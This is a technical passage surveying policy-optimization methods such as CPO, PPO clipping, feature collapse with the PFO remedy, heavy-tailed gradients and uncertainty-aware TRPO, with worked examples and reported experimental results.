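Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the algorithm that Achiam and colleagues introduced, adds a test of harm to TRPO's test of distance. The designer defines a cost, such as 1 for every step a robot spends in an unsafe place, and sets a limit d on the expected discounted total. An update must then satisfy two conditions:

- The estimated cost of the new policy is at most d. The estimate works like the surrogate for reward, so it too is reliable only near the old policy.
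- The average KL divergence from the previous policy is at most δ.

If an update meets both conditions exactly, the true cost is at most d + √(2δ)γc/(1 − γ)², where c is the largest absolute value of the average cost advantage in any situation. This is the earlier bound on TRPO's loss of reward, applied to cost, and it is just as loose at the usual settings. For a cost of at most 1 per step, it is informative only if c is below about 0.07. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that always keeps the cost within d, but its steps would be very small when γ is close to 1, so they used the looser version instead. TRPO's own guaranteed update had been replaced in the same way.

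CPO has some safeguards against the resulting errors. A line search shortens any step that fails either test on the sampled data. If the policy is already over the limit and no permitted step can bring it back, the algorithm takes a step chosen only to reduce cost. Achiam and colleagues also added a margin to the cost, based on the predicted chance of entering an unsafe state soon.

"Constrained Policy Optimization" (CPO) trained simulated robots to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, or to collect apples and avoid bombs. CPO kept the average cost, a measure of safety violations, close to its limit. A KL trust region alone did not keep costs down. Another method used the same kind of trust region but handled cost through a penalty that grew whenever the policy went over the limit. It usually ended within the limit but exceeded it during training. With a four-legged robot, the cost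 spiked once the robot learned to run, because the penalty was still too small.

Fixed penalties were hard to set. On the same task, a policy trained with a penalty of 1 collected reward but incurred very high cost, and one trained with a penalty of 5 never learned to earn any reward.

The cost estimate can be wrong for the same reasons as the auction critic. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trains a critic to overestimate the probability of failure. Its bound on failure is CPO's bound plus a term for sampling error, minus a term that grows with the overestimate. The method also checks each action during training and draws another if the critic's estimate of its risk is too high. In five simulated robot tasks, it reduced failures by up to half compared with earlier safe-exploration methods. It could not avoid all failures, because the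 critic needs some to learn from.

Ma, Ji and Gao (2024) observe in *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* that policies trained under a fixed cost limit tend to settle into safe behavior that earns little reward. Their method starts with a generous limit and tightens it, which gave higher reward at the same final limit. It suits only settings where some violations during training are acceptable.

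### What happens when a test is repeated

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents an algorithm that learns from recorded data and tests a new policy's performance directly. The user chooses a performance floor and an acceptable probability of error. The probability that the algorithm returns a policy below the floor is at most the chosen level. If the floor is the current policy's performance, the algorithm tests whether an update makes performance worse. The guarantee does not depend on how far the new policy is from the old one.

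This guarantee applies to only one round, but training takes many. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (ICML 2015) stated that the probability of accepting any bad policy over k rounds is at most twice the single-round level. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this to k times. At 5% per round, the bound is 50% after ten rounds and 100% after twenty, at which point it guarantees nothing.

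If the errors were independent, the figure after twenty rounds would be 64%. But the rounds share training data, and Thomas notes that nobody has shown this lower figure applies. Keeping the total at 5% over twenty rounds would require an error level of 0.25% in each round, which means collecting more data or rejecting more updates.

### Updates that must improve two things at once

*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) requires an update to both raise reward and lower risk. It measures risk from 0 to 1, where 0 means the policy never violates a constraint.

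At each update, the method computes the direction that raises reward fastest and the direction that lowers risk fastest. If the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, they conflict, so the method removes from each direction the part that opposes the other. It then adds what is left, giving more weight to the direction that was originally shorter.

For example, let the reward direction be (3, 0) and the risk direction (−0.6, 0.8). Their sum, (2.4, 0.8), would increase risk because the reward direction is longer. Removing from each direction the part that opposes the other leaves (1.92, 1.44) and (0, 0.8). Weights of ¼ and ¾ then give (0.48, 0.96), which improves both reward and risk. With the weights that Hao and colleagues chose, the result always points halfway between the two original directions.

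The step must also be short enough. If L is the largest curvature of either reward or risk, both improve at any step size below 1/(2L), a quarter of the limit for gradient descent on a quadratic. This holds for any angle between the directions, unless they are exactly opposed.

The proof assumes exact gradients and a single L that holds at every point training reaches. L can be very large near a cliff like the one in the auction. The expected reward there is a smooth function of the center of the bids, but its curvature grows in proportion to 1 divided by the squared spread. When the spread falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the curvature at the cliff rises 25-fold, so the permitted step shrinks by the same factor.

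In four simulated navigation tasks, with five runs per method, Hao and colleagues compared their method with several others, including CPO:

| Task | Violation rate, CPO | Violation rate, cone method | Reward, CPO | Reward, cone method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 50.2% | 4.9% | 22.4 | 23.7 |
| CarGoal | 46.9% | 0.5% | 12.7 | 28.6 |
| DoggoGoal | 4.8% | 0.3% | 25.7 | 25.1 |
| RacecarGoal | 26.1% | 4.5% | 17.7 | 13.9 |

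CPO limits average cost, which can still allow violations in many episodes, so its high violation rates do not necessarily mean that it broke its own limit. The cone method was clearly safer, but the comparison doesn't show how much the step limit contributed, because the methods differ in how they measure risk as well as in how they choose updates. The gradients were also estimates, which the theorem does not cover.

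### Training past the step limit

In limits such as 2/L and 1/(2L), curvature is a property of the problem. Cohen and colleagues found that in neural networks it also depends on the step size η. The curvature rises to 2/η and stays near it, a regime they call the edge of stability. In one run they waited until the curvature had settled at 200, then cut the step size by a third, which raised the limit to 300. The curvature immediately began to rise again and stopped only at the new limit, so the shorter step gave only a temporary safety margin.

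A step size small enough to stay below the limit can be impractical. When Cohen and colleagues traced the path a standard image classifier would take with vanishingly small steps, the curvature of its loss rose from 6.3 to about 2,228. Staying below the limit would have required a step size under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 iterations, whereas training with a step size of 0.16 took 329 iterations. They also tried a common textbook recommendation, setting the step size to 1 divided by the current curvature. This did much worse than a fixed step size based on the curvature at the start, even though the fixed step size often raised the loss.

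Cohen and colleagues could not explain why these runs did not diverge. Later work, including *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026), attributes this to self-stabilization. For a loss of ½kx², where the curvature k depends on other weights, x oscillates with growing amplitude when k exceeds 2/η. But the slope of the loss with respect to k is ½x², so gradient descent also pushes k down, increasingly hard as the oscillations grow. Once k falls below 2/η, the oscillations die away and the curvature can rise again.

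*The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) proves that, in two-layer linear networks, a steady oscillation between two points appears just past the critical step size, with an amplitude that starts at zero. Slightly exceeding the critical step size can therefore produce a small oscillation instead of divergence.

The curvature does not always settle at 2/η. In *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (2026), a small network trained with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, was predicted to settle at a curvature of about 100 but settled near 80, where the loss began to oscillate. A developer who checked only the predicted limit would have thought the run was still well short of instability. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) adds that the curvature rises during training only if it starts below the level at which it will settle.

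Exceeding a step limit by the same amount can be harmless in one problem and ruinous in another. Networks recover from these overshoots because the swings move them toward flatter regions, where the same step size is stable. In the three-class belief, an overshoot pushes some probabilities toward zero, where the curvature is greatest, so the next overshoot is even larger. In the auction, an overshoot moves the policy to where the reward is flat, so there is no slope to bring it back.

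Cohen and colleagues' precise results apply to training that uses the whole of a fixed dataset in every update. When each update uses a random sample, the curvature does not settle at a predictable value, though larger steps and smaller samples tend to keep it lower.

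## Clipping in PPO and the collapse of long training runs

TRPO estimates a natural gradient and runs a line search for every update. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) proposed replacing both with a simpler rule called ratio clipping. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) takes many ordinary gradient steps on each batch of data, and clipping is meant to keep the new policy near the one used to collect the batch. PPO became the standard algorithm of its kind, and language-model training often applies the same rule to each token. But clipping does not enforce a limit on how far the new policy can move from the old one, and policies still collapsed in long training runs on video games and simulated robots.

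### The objective and its four cases

For each sampled action, let r be the importance ratio, A the estimated advantage and c the clip width, often 0.2. PPO maximizes the average over the batch of

min(r × A, clip(r) × A),

where clip(r) is r itself between 1 − c and 1 + c, and the nearer of those two limits otherwise. Inside the range, both terms are the same and the action contributes its usual gradient. Outside it, the contribution depends on the sign of the advantage. With c = 0.2, the four cases are:

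| Advantage | Ratio | Value | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | min(1.5, 1.2) = 1.2 | None |
| +1 | 0.5 | min(0.5, 0.8) = 0.5 | Raises the action's probability |
| −1 | 0.5 | min(−0.5, −0.8) = −0.8 | None |
| −1 | 1.5 | min(−1.5, −1.2) = −1.5 | Lowers the action's probability |

The gradient disappears only when the policy has already moved far in the direction the advantage favors. If a good action has become less likely or a bad one more likely, the gradient remains and can correct the mistake. Taking the minimum preserves this correction. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, tried clipping the ratio without the minimum and got extremely poor results.

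The usual alternative to clipping is a penalty on KL divergence, with one coefficient for the whole batch. *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) shows that clipping has the same gradient as a KL term with a separate coefficient for each action. That coefficient is zero for most actions, and where clipping removes the gradient, the coefficient takes the value that cancels it. This result nearly restates the table, but it helps explain why the two methods perform differently. A single coefficient large enough to restrain a few extreme ratios also limits the updates to all the other actions.

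In Colletti and Holzinger's tests, KL penalties roughly matched clipping on easier tasks but fell behind on two harder ones. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, clipping scored 2,193, against 16 for a fixed penalty and 159 for one that adapted during training. On Humanoid, the scores in the same order were 660, 342 and 553. They chose the settings using three other tasks, so different penalty settings might have done better on these two. They cite earlier work by Hsu and colleagues in which a KL penalty matched or beat clipping on other kinds of problems.

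### How ratios leave the range

PPO saves data by reusing each batch. In a common setup for simulated robots, the policy acts for 2,048 steps, and the algorithm then makes ten passes (epochs) over those steps in groups of 64, for a total of 320 gradient steps per batch. At the first gradient step, every ratio is 1, so, as *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) points out, the step is identical to one without clipping, and nothing in the objective limits its length.

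Suppose an action has a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage, and one gradient step adds 1 to its log-odds. Its probability rises to 0.23, so the ratio of new to old probability is 2.3. Clipping now removes the action's gradient, but it does not bring the ratio back down to the clipping limit of 1.2.

A clipped ratio can also keep rising, because the network uses the same weights for every situation and updates for other actions can push the ratio further past the limit. Wang and colleagues proved that a small enough step does this whenever the gradient of the whole objective points partly in the direction that moves the ratio outward. Momentum, which carries part of an optimizer's previous steps into the next one, can have the same effect. In their experiments, the largest ratios exceeded 4 on almost all tasks, even though the upper limit was 1.2.

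In a check of a million samples, the condition held in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task, so outward pushes are common. But the condition requires only that two directions overlap positively, which unrelated directions would do about half the time. The figures are therefore weak evidence that the gradients of different samples systematically line up.

Keeping the ratio in range does not guarantee a small KL divergence. A batch usually contains one action from each situation, so the ratio measures the change in that action's probability but not in the others. Suppose the old policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the batch contains the first. A new policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001 has a ratio of 1 for the sampled action, but its KL divergence from the old policy is 0.91 nats, about 90 times TRPO's usual limit. Wang and colleagues proved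 that the divergence can be infinite even when the ratio stays in range.

"Truly Proximal Policy Optimization" first proposes rollback, which reverses the gradient outside the clipping range. With an advantage of +1 and a rollback strength of 0.5, a probability ratio of 1.5 gives an objective of 1.05, compared with 1.2 under clipping, so maximizing the objective moves the ratio back toward the range. The final version, Truly PPO, measures KL divergence at each state and adds a penalty only when the divergence passes a threshold and the action's term in the objective has improved. The paper reports better performance and faster learning than with PPO. It also proves that performance never falls, but only with a penalty as impractically large as the one in the TRPO theorem.

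*Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) also replaces clipping, in its case with a penalty on the ratio itself.

### Tests of whether clipping makes PPO stable

The original evidence for clipping came from seven simulated robot tasks, each run three times for a million steps. The scores were scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, the best KL penalty averaged 0.74, and PPO with neither averaged −0.39. The negative average came from one task, a running robot called half cheetah, where the policy ended up far worse than random. All versions used the same settings except those for the clip or penalty. Removing the bound was therefore harmful at a step size that worked well with one, but the experiment did not test whether a smaller step size would have prevented the harm.

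Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Are Deep Policy Gradient Algorithms Truly Policy Gradient Algorithms?*, noticed that the standard PPO code contained several features that were not part of the core algorithm. They tested four of them in all 16 combinations:

- limiting how far the critic's estimates can change
- rescaling the rewards
- initializing the weights in a particular way
- reducing the step size over the course of training

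The last three were crucial to PPO's best results on Humanoid. The same group's 2020 study listed nine such details and compared PPO and TRPO with and without them, training at least 80 policies for each result:

| Method | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without the details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
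| TRPO without the details | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO without clipping, details tuned | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Engstrom and colleagues found that implementation details mattered more than the choice between PPO and TRPO. PPO without clipping came close to the full version on two of the three tasks, and they concluded that clipping is not necessary for high performance.

The versions without clipping used policy step sizes 5 to 7.5 times smaller than full PPO's and capped the length of the gradient, so their results may show only that clipping can be removed when other limits are tight. Together with the score of −0.39 in the original tests, this suggests that PPO needs some limit on how far it moves per batch, and that clipping allows larger steps than would otherwise be safe. Wang and colleagues also disputed the view that clipping contributes little, finding that it restrains the policy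 and helps keep training stable even though it does not strictly limit the ratio.

Engstrom and colleagues also measured how far policies moved on Humanoid. The largest ratio regularly exceeded the clip limit, but the average KL divergence stayed below 0.07, the limit they had set for TRPO. Both can be true because a few extreme ratios among 2,048 samples barely affect the average. The average KL rose throughout training in PPO without the implementation details, but peaked halfway and then fell in PPO with them. Both versions used the same clipping, so the optimizer and the implementation details determined much of how far the policy moved.

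Staying close to the old policy helps only if the surrogate is accurate nearby. Ilyas and colleagues found that with about 2,000 samples per update, the estimated gradient was often almost unrelated to the true one, even in runs that were improving. The critic's estimates were off by about 50%. On Humanoid, raising the surrogate also raised the true reward early in training but lowered the true reward later.

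### Collapse in longer runs

Moalla and colleagues asked why clipping fails to prevent a policy from collapsing late in training. They trained PPO on six Atari games and on four robots simulated in MuJoCo (Ant, Half Cheetah, Humanoid and Hopper). They trained each robot with two different activation functions, which turn a neuron's summed input into its output. The games ran for 100 million frames, and the robots ran for 5 million steps, five times as long as in the original PPO tests. They kept the step size constant and ran each setting five times.

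The experiments varied the number of epochs per batch to make the problem appear sooner, using 4, 6 or 8 for the games and 10, 15 or 20 for the robots. More epochs mean more gradient steps on old data before the policy gathers a new batch. Changing the clip width had no consistent effect on when collapse occurred, so narrowing the range was not a reliable way to delay it.

The main measurement was the feature rank. The features are the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, from which it computes the action probabilities. Their rank is the number of independent directions needed to account for 99% of their variation across situations. A network with 512 neurons in this layer but a rank of 3 represents every situation with roughly three numbers.

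The rank declined in five of the six games and in seven of the eight robot setups (four robots with two activation functions each). Performance collapsed in three of the six games and for three of the four robots. Even with the standard four epochs, policies on the games Phoenix and NameThisGame collapsed when training lasted long enough (200 million steps on Phoenix).

The failures followed a similar course:

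1. The inputs to the neurons in the last hidden layer grew steadily larger, in every game and robot task.
2. The feature rank began to fall, and more neurons died. With the activation function used for the games, a neuron outputs zero whenever its summed input is negative. A neuron whose input is negative in every situation always outputs zero and receives no gradient, so training on the same situations cannot revive it.
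3. As the rank approached its lowest values, some ratios moved far outside the clip range. On the robots, some ratios went toward zero and others toward infinity.
4. In the games, with almost every neuron in the layer dead, the network's output depended only on a constant. The policy then chose actions with the same probabilities in every situation, and its performance collapsed.
5. The network also lost the ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Moalla and colleagues measured this by training saved copies of the network to imitate a randomly initialized one. Copies from around the time of collapse did much worse at this than earlier copies, and each new batch brought less improvement in the PPO objective.

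The collapsed policies in the games still had high entropy because they spread probability widely in every situation. An entropy monitor would therefore have missed them, although it would have flagged the language-model run that collapsed on code editing. The sign of collapse in the game policies is that their action probabilities no longer vary between situations.

The critic usually did not cause the collapse. On Phoenix, the critic's feature rank was still high when the policy collapsed. In most environments, it declined only after performance had fallen and rewards had become rarer. The exception was Gravitar, a game with few rewards, where the rank collapsed first.

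### Why clipping fails when features collapse

PPO clips each action separately. Once clipping has removed an action's gradient, the method relies on updates elsewhere leaving that action's probability roughly unchanged. This is approximately true when the network represents situations with many different features, because the gradients from different situations then point in largely unrelated directions. Moalla and colleagues constructed an example with only one feature left to show how this fails.

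Suppose there are two situations, X and Y, and two actions, the first of which has a positive advantage in both. The surviving feature equals 1 in X and 3 in Y, and the log-odds of the first action are this feature times a single weight w. With w = 0, the first action's probability is 0.5 in both situations. A clip width of 0.1 should stop that probability from rising above 0.55.

Training raises w in small steps. Y reaches 0.55 first, when w is 0.067, and stops contributing to the objective's gradient. The probability in X is still 0.517, so updates for X continue to raise w until X reaches 0.55 too, at w = 0.2. By then the probability in Y is 0.65, a ratio of 1.29, so Y has changed by nearly three times what the clip should allow.

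If the feature has opposite signs in the two situations, each step that makes the action more likely in X makes it less likely in Y, and vice versa, even though the advantage is positive in both. Updates from one situation can then push the action's probability in the other below where it started. With a separate feature for each situation, neither problem would arise, and both probabilities would stop near 0.55.

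This gives a specific reason for gradients to align as Wang and colleagues' theorem requires. Moalla and colleagues argued that earlier explanations, such as momentum, lacked evidence that they caused this alignment in practice. Their data fit the one-feature example. On Phoenix, they found no significant relationship between feature rank and the most extreme ratios while the rank was high. Once the rank fell to single digits, the ratios dropped far below the clip limit.

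### A limit on changes in features

Moalla and colleagues' remedy, Proximal Feature Optimization (PFO), penalizes changes inside the network. For each state in the batch, the penalty is the squared distance between the last hidden layer's pre-activations (its values before the activation function is applied) under the new policy and those under the policy that gathered the data. Using pre-activations instead of outputs matters because a dead neuron's output stays at zero and would provide no gradient. A second version also penalizes changes in earlier layers.

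Like clipping, PFO limits change relative to the policy that gathered the latest batch. It therefore discourages rapid change within a batch but does not tie the network to its original features. Moalla and colleagues scaled the PFO penalty to match the size of the PPO objective and did not tune it for performance.

They tested PFO where collapse had been worst, with 15 runs per game across the three epoch settings. On Phoenix and NameThisGame, none of the runs with PFO collapsed. Fewer neurons died, the feature rank stayed higher, and the ratios stayed closer to the clip range. The best runs also scored slightly higher than the best runs without PFO. PFO also reduced collapse in the longer Phoenix runs with standard settings.

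Other remedies were less reliable:

- **Sharing layers between the policy and the critic.** This reduced collapse on Phoenix and NameThisGame, where rewards are frequent. On Gravitar, the critic's features collapsed and took the policy's with them. When Moalla and colleagues hid 90% of the rewards on Phoenix, sharing became harmful there too, which supports their explanation that rare rewards are the problem.
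- **Changing the optimizer's memory.** PPO normally uses the Adam optimizer, which keeps running averages of past gradients. As the policy changes, these averages become out of date. Resetting them for every batch, or making one of them fade faster, raised the feature rank and reduced extreme ratios in the games, but some runs still collapsed.

### Which failure comes first

The timing suggests that the features deteriorate before the ratios become extreme. The neurons' inputs grow from early in training, whereas the extreme ratios appear close to collapse. Ratios outside the clipping range also do not cause collapse on their own, because Engstrom and colleagues regularly saw them in successful runs.

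There is also evidence that larger policy changes damage the features. Extra epochs, which let the policy move further on each batch, made the features deteriorate faster. Moalla and colleagues describe a snowball effect in which poor features make clipping less effective, and the resulting large policy changes damage the features further. They apply this explanation mainly to the period around collapse and do not claim to know what starts the deterioration.

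PFO limits changes in the features, which also limits changes in the policy because the action probabilities depend on the features. It may therefore have worked by preserving the features, by acting as a tighter trust region, or both. None of Moalla and colleagues' remedies enforced a KL limit at every update without restricting the features. An experiment that did so would be more decisive, because if the rank still fell, large policy changes could not be the main cause.

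These results also come from small networks. The robot policies had two layers of 64 neurons, and none of the networks used weight decay or normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside a network. Normalization could matter a great deal, because growth in those signals was the first sign of trouble. The rate of collapse in these runs is therefore not a reliable guide to the rate in large modern networks. Colletti and Holzinger's 2026 experiments do not fill this gap, since their networks were the same size and their robot runs lasted only a million steps.

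### What current theory guarantees

*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the policy, the critic, clipping and repeated use of each batch together. Earlier proofs mostly treated these separately. Under its assumptions, the true gradient of expected reward becomes small on average during training, down to a floor set by several sources of error.

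Clipping is one of those sources because it discards some of the gradient. Its contribution to the floor is proportional to κ(1 + 1/c)², where c is the clip width and κ is a separate limit on average KL divergence. This is 36κ at a clip width of 0.2 and 121κ at 0.1, so a narrower clip weakens the guarantee. Changes in the situations the policy encounters contribute a similar term, κ(1 + √H)², where H is the episode length, which is about 1,060κ for 1,000 steps. Both terms shrink as κ does, so in this proof the KL limit provides the protection that people usually attribute to clipping.

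Su and colleagues assume that the KL limit holds at every gradient step. PPO's objective does not ensure this, as the escaping ratios show. Many implementations add a check that stops the passes over a batch once the measured KL divergence grows too large. This check comes closer to what the theorem requires, but it uses sampled data and can miss changes elsewhere. The theorem also assumes that every relevant action keeps some minimum probability and that the critic can represent the true values exactly. Su and colleagues state that their results do not cover PPO with unrestricted neural networks.

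Even where the assumptions hold, a small gradient does not imply a good policy. In the simulated auction, a policy that lost every bid had almost no gradient, and a network full of dead neurons can also have a very small one. The theorem limits how much the gradient can keep changing the policy, but training may still have stalled at a collapsed policy.

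## Noisy gradients: what clipping protects against

Training methods estimate each gradient from a batch of samples, and a few extreme ones can dominate the estimate. PPO's ratio clipping drops some samples whose probabilities have moved too far. Gradient clipping, a separate rule, shortens the whole gradient when its length exceeds a threshold. Clipping works well against rare random outliers, but it cannot correct an error that points the same way in every batch.

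### How importance ratios become heavy-tailed

A quantity is heavy-tailed if its extreme values are common enough to dominate its average or variance. Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021), in *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, show how easily this happens to importance ratios. Suppose a policy draws its action x from a bell curve centered on zero, and an update changes the spread of the curve from σ₂ to σ₁. The importance ratio is then

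(σ₂/σ₁) × exp(½x²(1/σ₂² − 1/σ₁²)).

If the new curve is narrower, the ratio never exceeds σ₂/σ₁. If it is wider, the ratio grows without limit as the action x moves away from the center. The old policy rarely takes actions far from the center, but when it does, the ratio is very large. The chance of a ratio above t falls roughly as t to the power −a, where a = σ₁²/(σ₁² − σ₂²) is the tail index. A lower index means heavier tails, and the variance is finite only if the index is above 2.

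| Increase in spread | KL, old to new (nats) | Tail index | Ratio for an action 4 old spreads from the center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.009 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| 20% | 0.030 | 3.3 | 9.6 |
| 41% | 0.097 | 2.0 | 39 |

The ratio's variance becomes infinite when the policy's spread grows by 41%. A KL limit of 0.01 nats, TRPO's usual setting, allows the spread to grow by about 11%, so the variance stays finite in any situation where the limit holds. In this example, keeping policies close also limits outliers, so it is hard to tell which of the two effects helps training.

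### Where PPO's outliers come from

Garg and colleagues measured the tails of PPO's gradients on eight simulated robot tasks, with 30 runs per task. They report the fourth root of kurtosis, which is about 1.31 for a bell curve. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. Each estimate used 64 gradients, which limits the reported value to about 2.8, however heavy the tails are. The measure can therefore show whether the tails are getting heavier, but not what the tail index is.

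Most of these tests used a version of PPO without its three clipping rules, which limit the ratios, changes in the critic's estimates and the length of the gradient. The first measurements were of the opening gradient step on each batch, where every ratio is 1. The tails of the gradient distribution grew heavier as training went on, and dividing each gradient by its advantage removed the effect. The outliers therefore came from the advantages, mainly the negative ones. The critic's value estimates tended to be too high for actions with negative advantages.

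On later steps with the same batch, the ratios became a second source of outliers. This effect was strongest early in training and much larger in the policy's gradients than in the critic's.

Two further experiments tested whether the outliers were harmful. Capping large negative advantages, with a threshold tuned for each task, improved performance on five of the eight tasks. In the version without clipping, raising the number of passes over each batch from 10 to 20 or 30 gave the ratios heavier tails, lowered the reward and made training unstable. The average KL divergence between successive policies stayed low in these runs, so monitoring it would not have revealed the instability.

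Ratio clipping removes only some of these outliers. If a bad action has become more likely, PPO's objective keeps the full ratio, so a ratio of 10 and an advantage of −5 contribute −50 to the objective. Negative advantages are also the ones with heavy tails, so ratio clipping leaves some of the largest outliers in place. Capping the gradient's length limits their effect.

### A robust average in place of clipping

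If clipping helps by reducing the influence of outliers, other ways of reducing it should work as well. Garg and colleagues tried the geometric median-of-means, which splits the batch into blocks, averages the gradients in each block, and takes the point with the smallest total distance to the block averages. For a model with a single weight, that point is the ordinary median of the block averages. If five blocks have averages of 1, 2, 1, 3 and 98, their mean is 21 and their median is 2.

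This estimate helps most in unlucky batches. For a batch of n gradients with total variance v, the error exceeded with probability p can be as large as √(v/(np)) with the ordinary average. With the median-of-means, it is √(v·log(1/p)/n), up to a constant factor. Ignoring that constant, the first error is nearly five times the second at p = 0.01. The result assumes a finite variance, so it does not cover the 41% case in the table.

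On seven of the eight tasks, the robust average clearly outperformed PPO without clipping and nearly matched full PPO. Garg and colleagues conclude that PPO's clipping rules mainly offset heavy tails in the gradients.

Their own measurements support part of this conclusion. They had tuned the unclipped version to a small step size, and the average KL divergence between its successive policies was about the same as PPO's. The unclipped runs still did worse than PPO, so larger average policy changes are unlikely to be the reason.

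But the experiment used a small step size, so it did not test clipping where it might be needed to keep the new policy close to the old one. In the original PPO tests, removing the clip at a larger step size made the half-cheetah robot perform far worse than a random policy. Clipping could limit outliers at small step sizes and keep the policy from changing too much at large ones.

The experiment also removed all three rules together, so it does not show which one mattered. In the tests by Engstrom and colleagues described earlier, PPO without ratio clipping still capped gradient length and nearly matched full PPO on two of three tasks, which suggests that the cap provides much of the benefit. Median-of-means is also a kind of bound, because it prevents a few extreme blocks from producing a long step.

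### What gradient clipping guarantees

Outliers are a problem for any fixed step size. *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?* (Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues, 2019) considers gradient descent on f(x) = ½x², where each measured slope is x plus random noise ξ with an average of zero. A step of size η moves x to (1 − η)x − ηξ, and the expected square of this new value is at least η² times the variance of ξ. If the variance is infinite, so is the expected squared error after a single step, however small η is. Many runs may still look fine, but occasional huge steps dominate the average error.

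Gradient clipping multiplies a gradient g by τ/‖g‖ when its length ‖g‖ exceeds a threshold τ, so with learning rate η, no step is longer than ητ. Zhang and colleagues proved that clipping is enough for convergence even when the noise has infinite variance, provided that the noise's length raised to some power α between 1 and 2 has a finite average. For a smooth but possibly non-convex loss, the gradient after k steps shrinks in proportion to k^(−(α − 1)/(3α − 2)).

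With ordinary noise (α = 2), reducing the gradient tenfold takes 10,000 times as many steps. At α = 1.5 it takes 100,000 times as many, and at α = 1.2 it takes 100 million. Zhang and colleagues also proved that no method can beat these rates in the worst case by more than a constant factor. Clipping makes training possible under very heavy tails, but training can still be extremely slow.

Clipping introduces bias. Suppose a gradient is −1 nine times in ten and +19 once in ten. Its average is +1. With a threshold of 5, the average becomes 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 5 = −0.4, so training moves in the wrong direction. Here the outlier carries the useful information, as it might in reinforcement learning when success is rare. A threshold of 19 would remove the bias, but it would also let through noise of that size. The convergence proofs use a threshold that balances bias against noise.

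Bias also accumulates faster than noise. Over 10,000 steps, independent random errors add up to roughly 100 times the size of a single error, while a constant error adds up to 10,000 times its size. Limiting the length of each step does not prevent bias from accumulating faster.

To see whether real training has such noise, Zhang and colleagues compared two networks. The gradients of ResNet-50, an image classifier, stayed close to their average. Those of BERT, a language model, had heavy tails, and their estimated variance had not settled after about ten million samples. Consistent with this, plain gradient descent works well for ResNet but does much worse than the Adam optimizer on BERT. The noise in BERT's gradients also became more concentrated during training, so a clipping threshold that suits the start may not suit the end. A version of clipping that tracked the noise level separately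 for each weight outperformed Adam on BERT.

Some optimizers limit the effect of outlier gradients without an explicit threshold. AdaGrad divides each gradient by the square root of the sum of all squared gradients so far, including the current one. A single gradient therefore cannot move a weight by more than the learning rate η, but a very large one makes all later steps shorter. *Can Adaptive Gradient Methods Converge under Heavy-Tailed Noise?* (2026) studies how AdaGrad behaves when the gradient noise is heavy-tailed.

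### Shorter steps when samples are few

A fixed threshold takes no account of how much data supports a gradient. Queeney, Paschalidis and Cassandras (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Policy Optimization*, built this into TRPO's trust region. TRPO requires ½ΔᵀFΔ ≤ δ, where Δ is the change in the weights and F is the Fisher information matrix. The new method, UA-TRPO, replaces F with

M = F + cR²Σ.

Σ is the covariance of the gradient samples, so it is large in directions where they vary widely, and c sets the strength of the added term. R² is roughly the number of weights divided by the number of samples. For a policy with 5,000 weights, R² is about 5.3 with 1,000 samples and 0.11 with 50,000. If the added term is three times as large as F in some direction, M is four times F there, so the longest allowed step is half as long for the same δ.

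Queeney and colleagues derived this from a lower bound on improvement that holds for every gradient within a confidence region around the estimate. They assumed the noise has light tails, which follows if rewards and the gradients of the log probabilities are bounded. UA-TRPO takes one step per batch, so large importance ratios do not build up as they do in PPO. But Garg and colleagues found heavy tails in the advantages even on the first step, so the confidence region may be too small in practice.

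The UA-TRPO experiments covered four robot tasks with 50 runs each, updating the policy after every 1,000 simulated steps, which can be a single episode. The original TRPO experiments used at least 50 times as much data per update. With so little data, almost 40% of the updates that TRPO proposed had at least twice the intended KL divergence, and almost 20% had at least three times as much. TRPO's line search then had to shorten them. The policies had about 5,000 weights, so 1,000 simulated steps left many directions in which the data gave no information about KL. UA-TRPO kept its updates to directions that the data covered, and its proposed updates were close to the intended size.

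UA-TRPO's clearest benefit was in the worst runs. On the hopper, the average reward of the worst fifth of TRPO runs fell during training, while UA-TRPO did better both in its worst runs and on average. On the other three tasks, the two methods' average rewards did not differ significantly.

Queeney and colleagues then shifted every component of the gradient by one standard error against the estimated direction, to imitate an unlucky sample. Both methods did worse, but UA-TRPO scored 98% higher than TRPO on the half cheetah task and 66% higher on the walker task.

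Queeney and colleagues set c so that UA-TRPO's average KL divergence per update matched TRPO's. Shorter steps overall therefore do not explain these results. UA-TRPO moved less where the data were noisy and further where they were reliable, which suggests that how a method distributes its allowed movement can matter as much as the total.

### Caps on attention logits in large training runs

Large language models can become unstable even when the size of every update is controlled. During pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, the loss sometimes jumps. Some of these spikes fade, but others ruin the training run.

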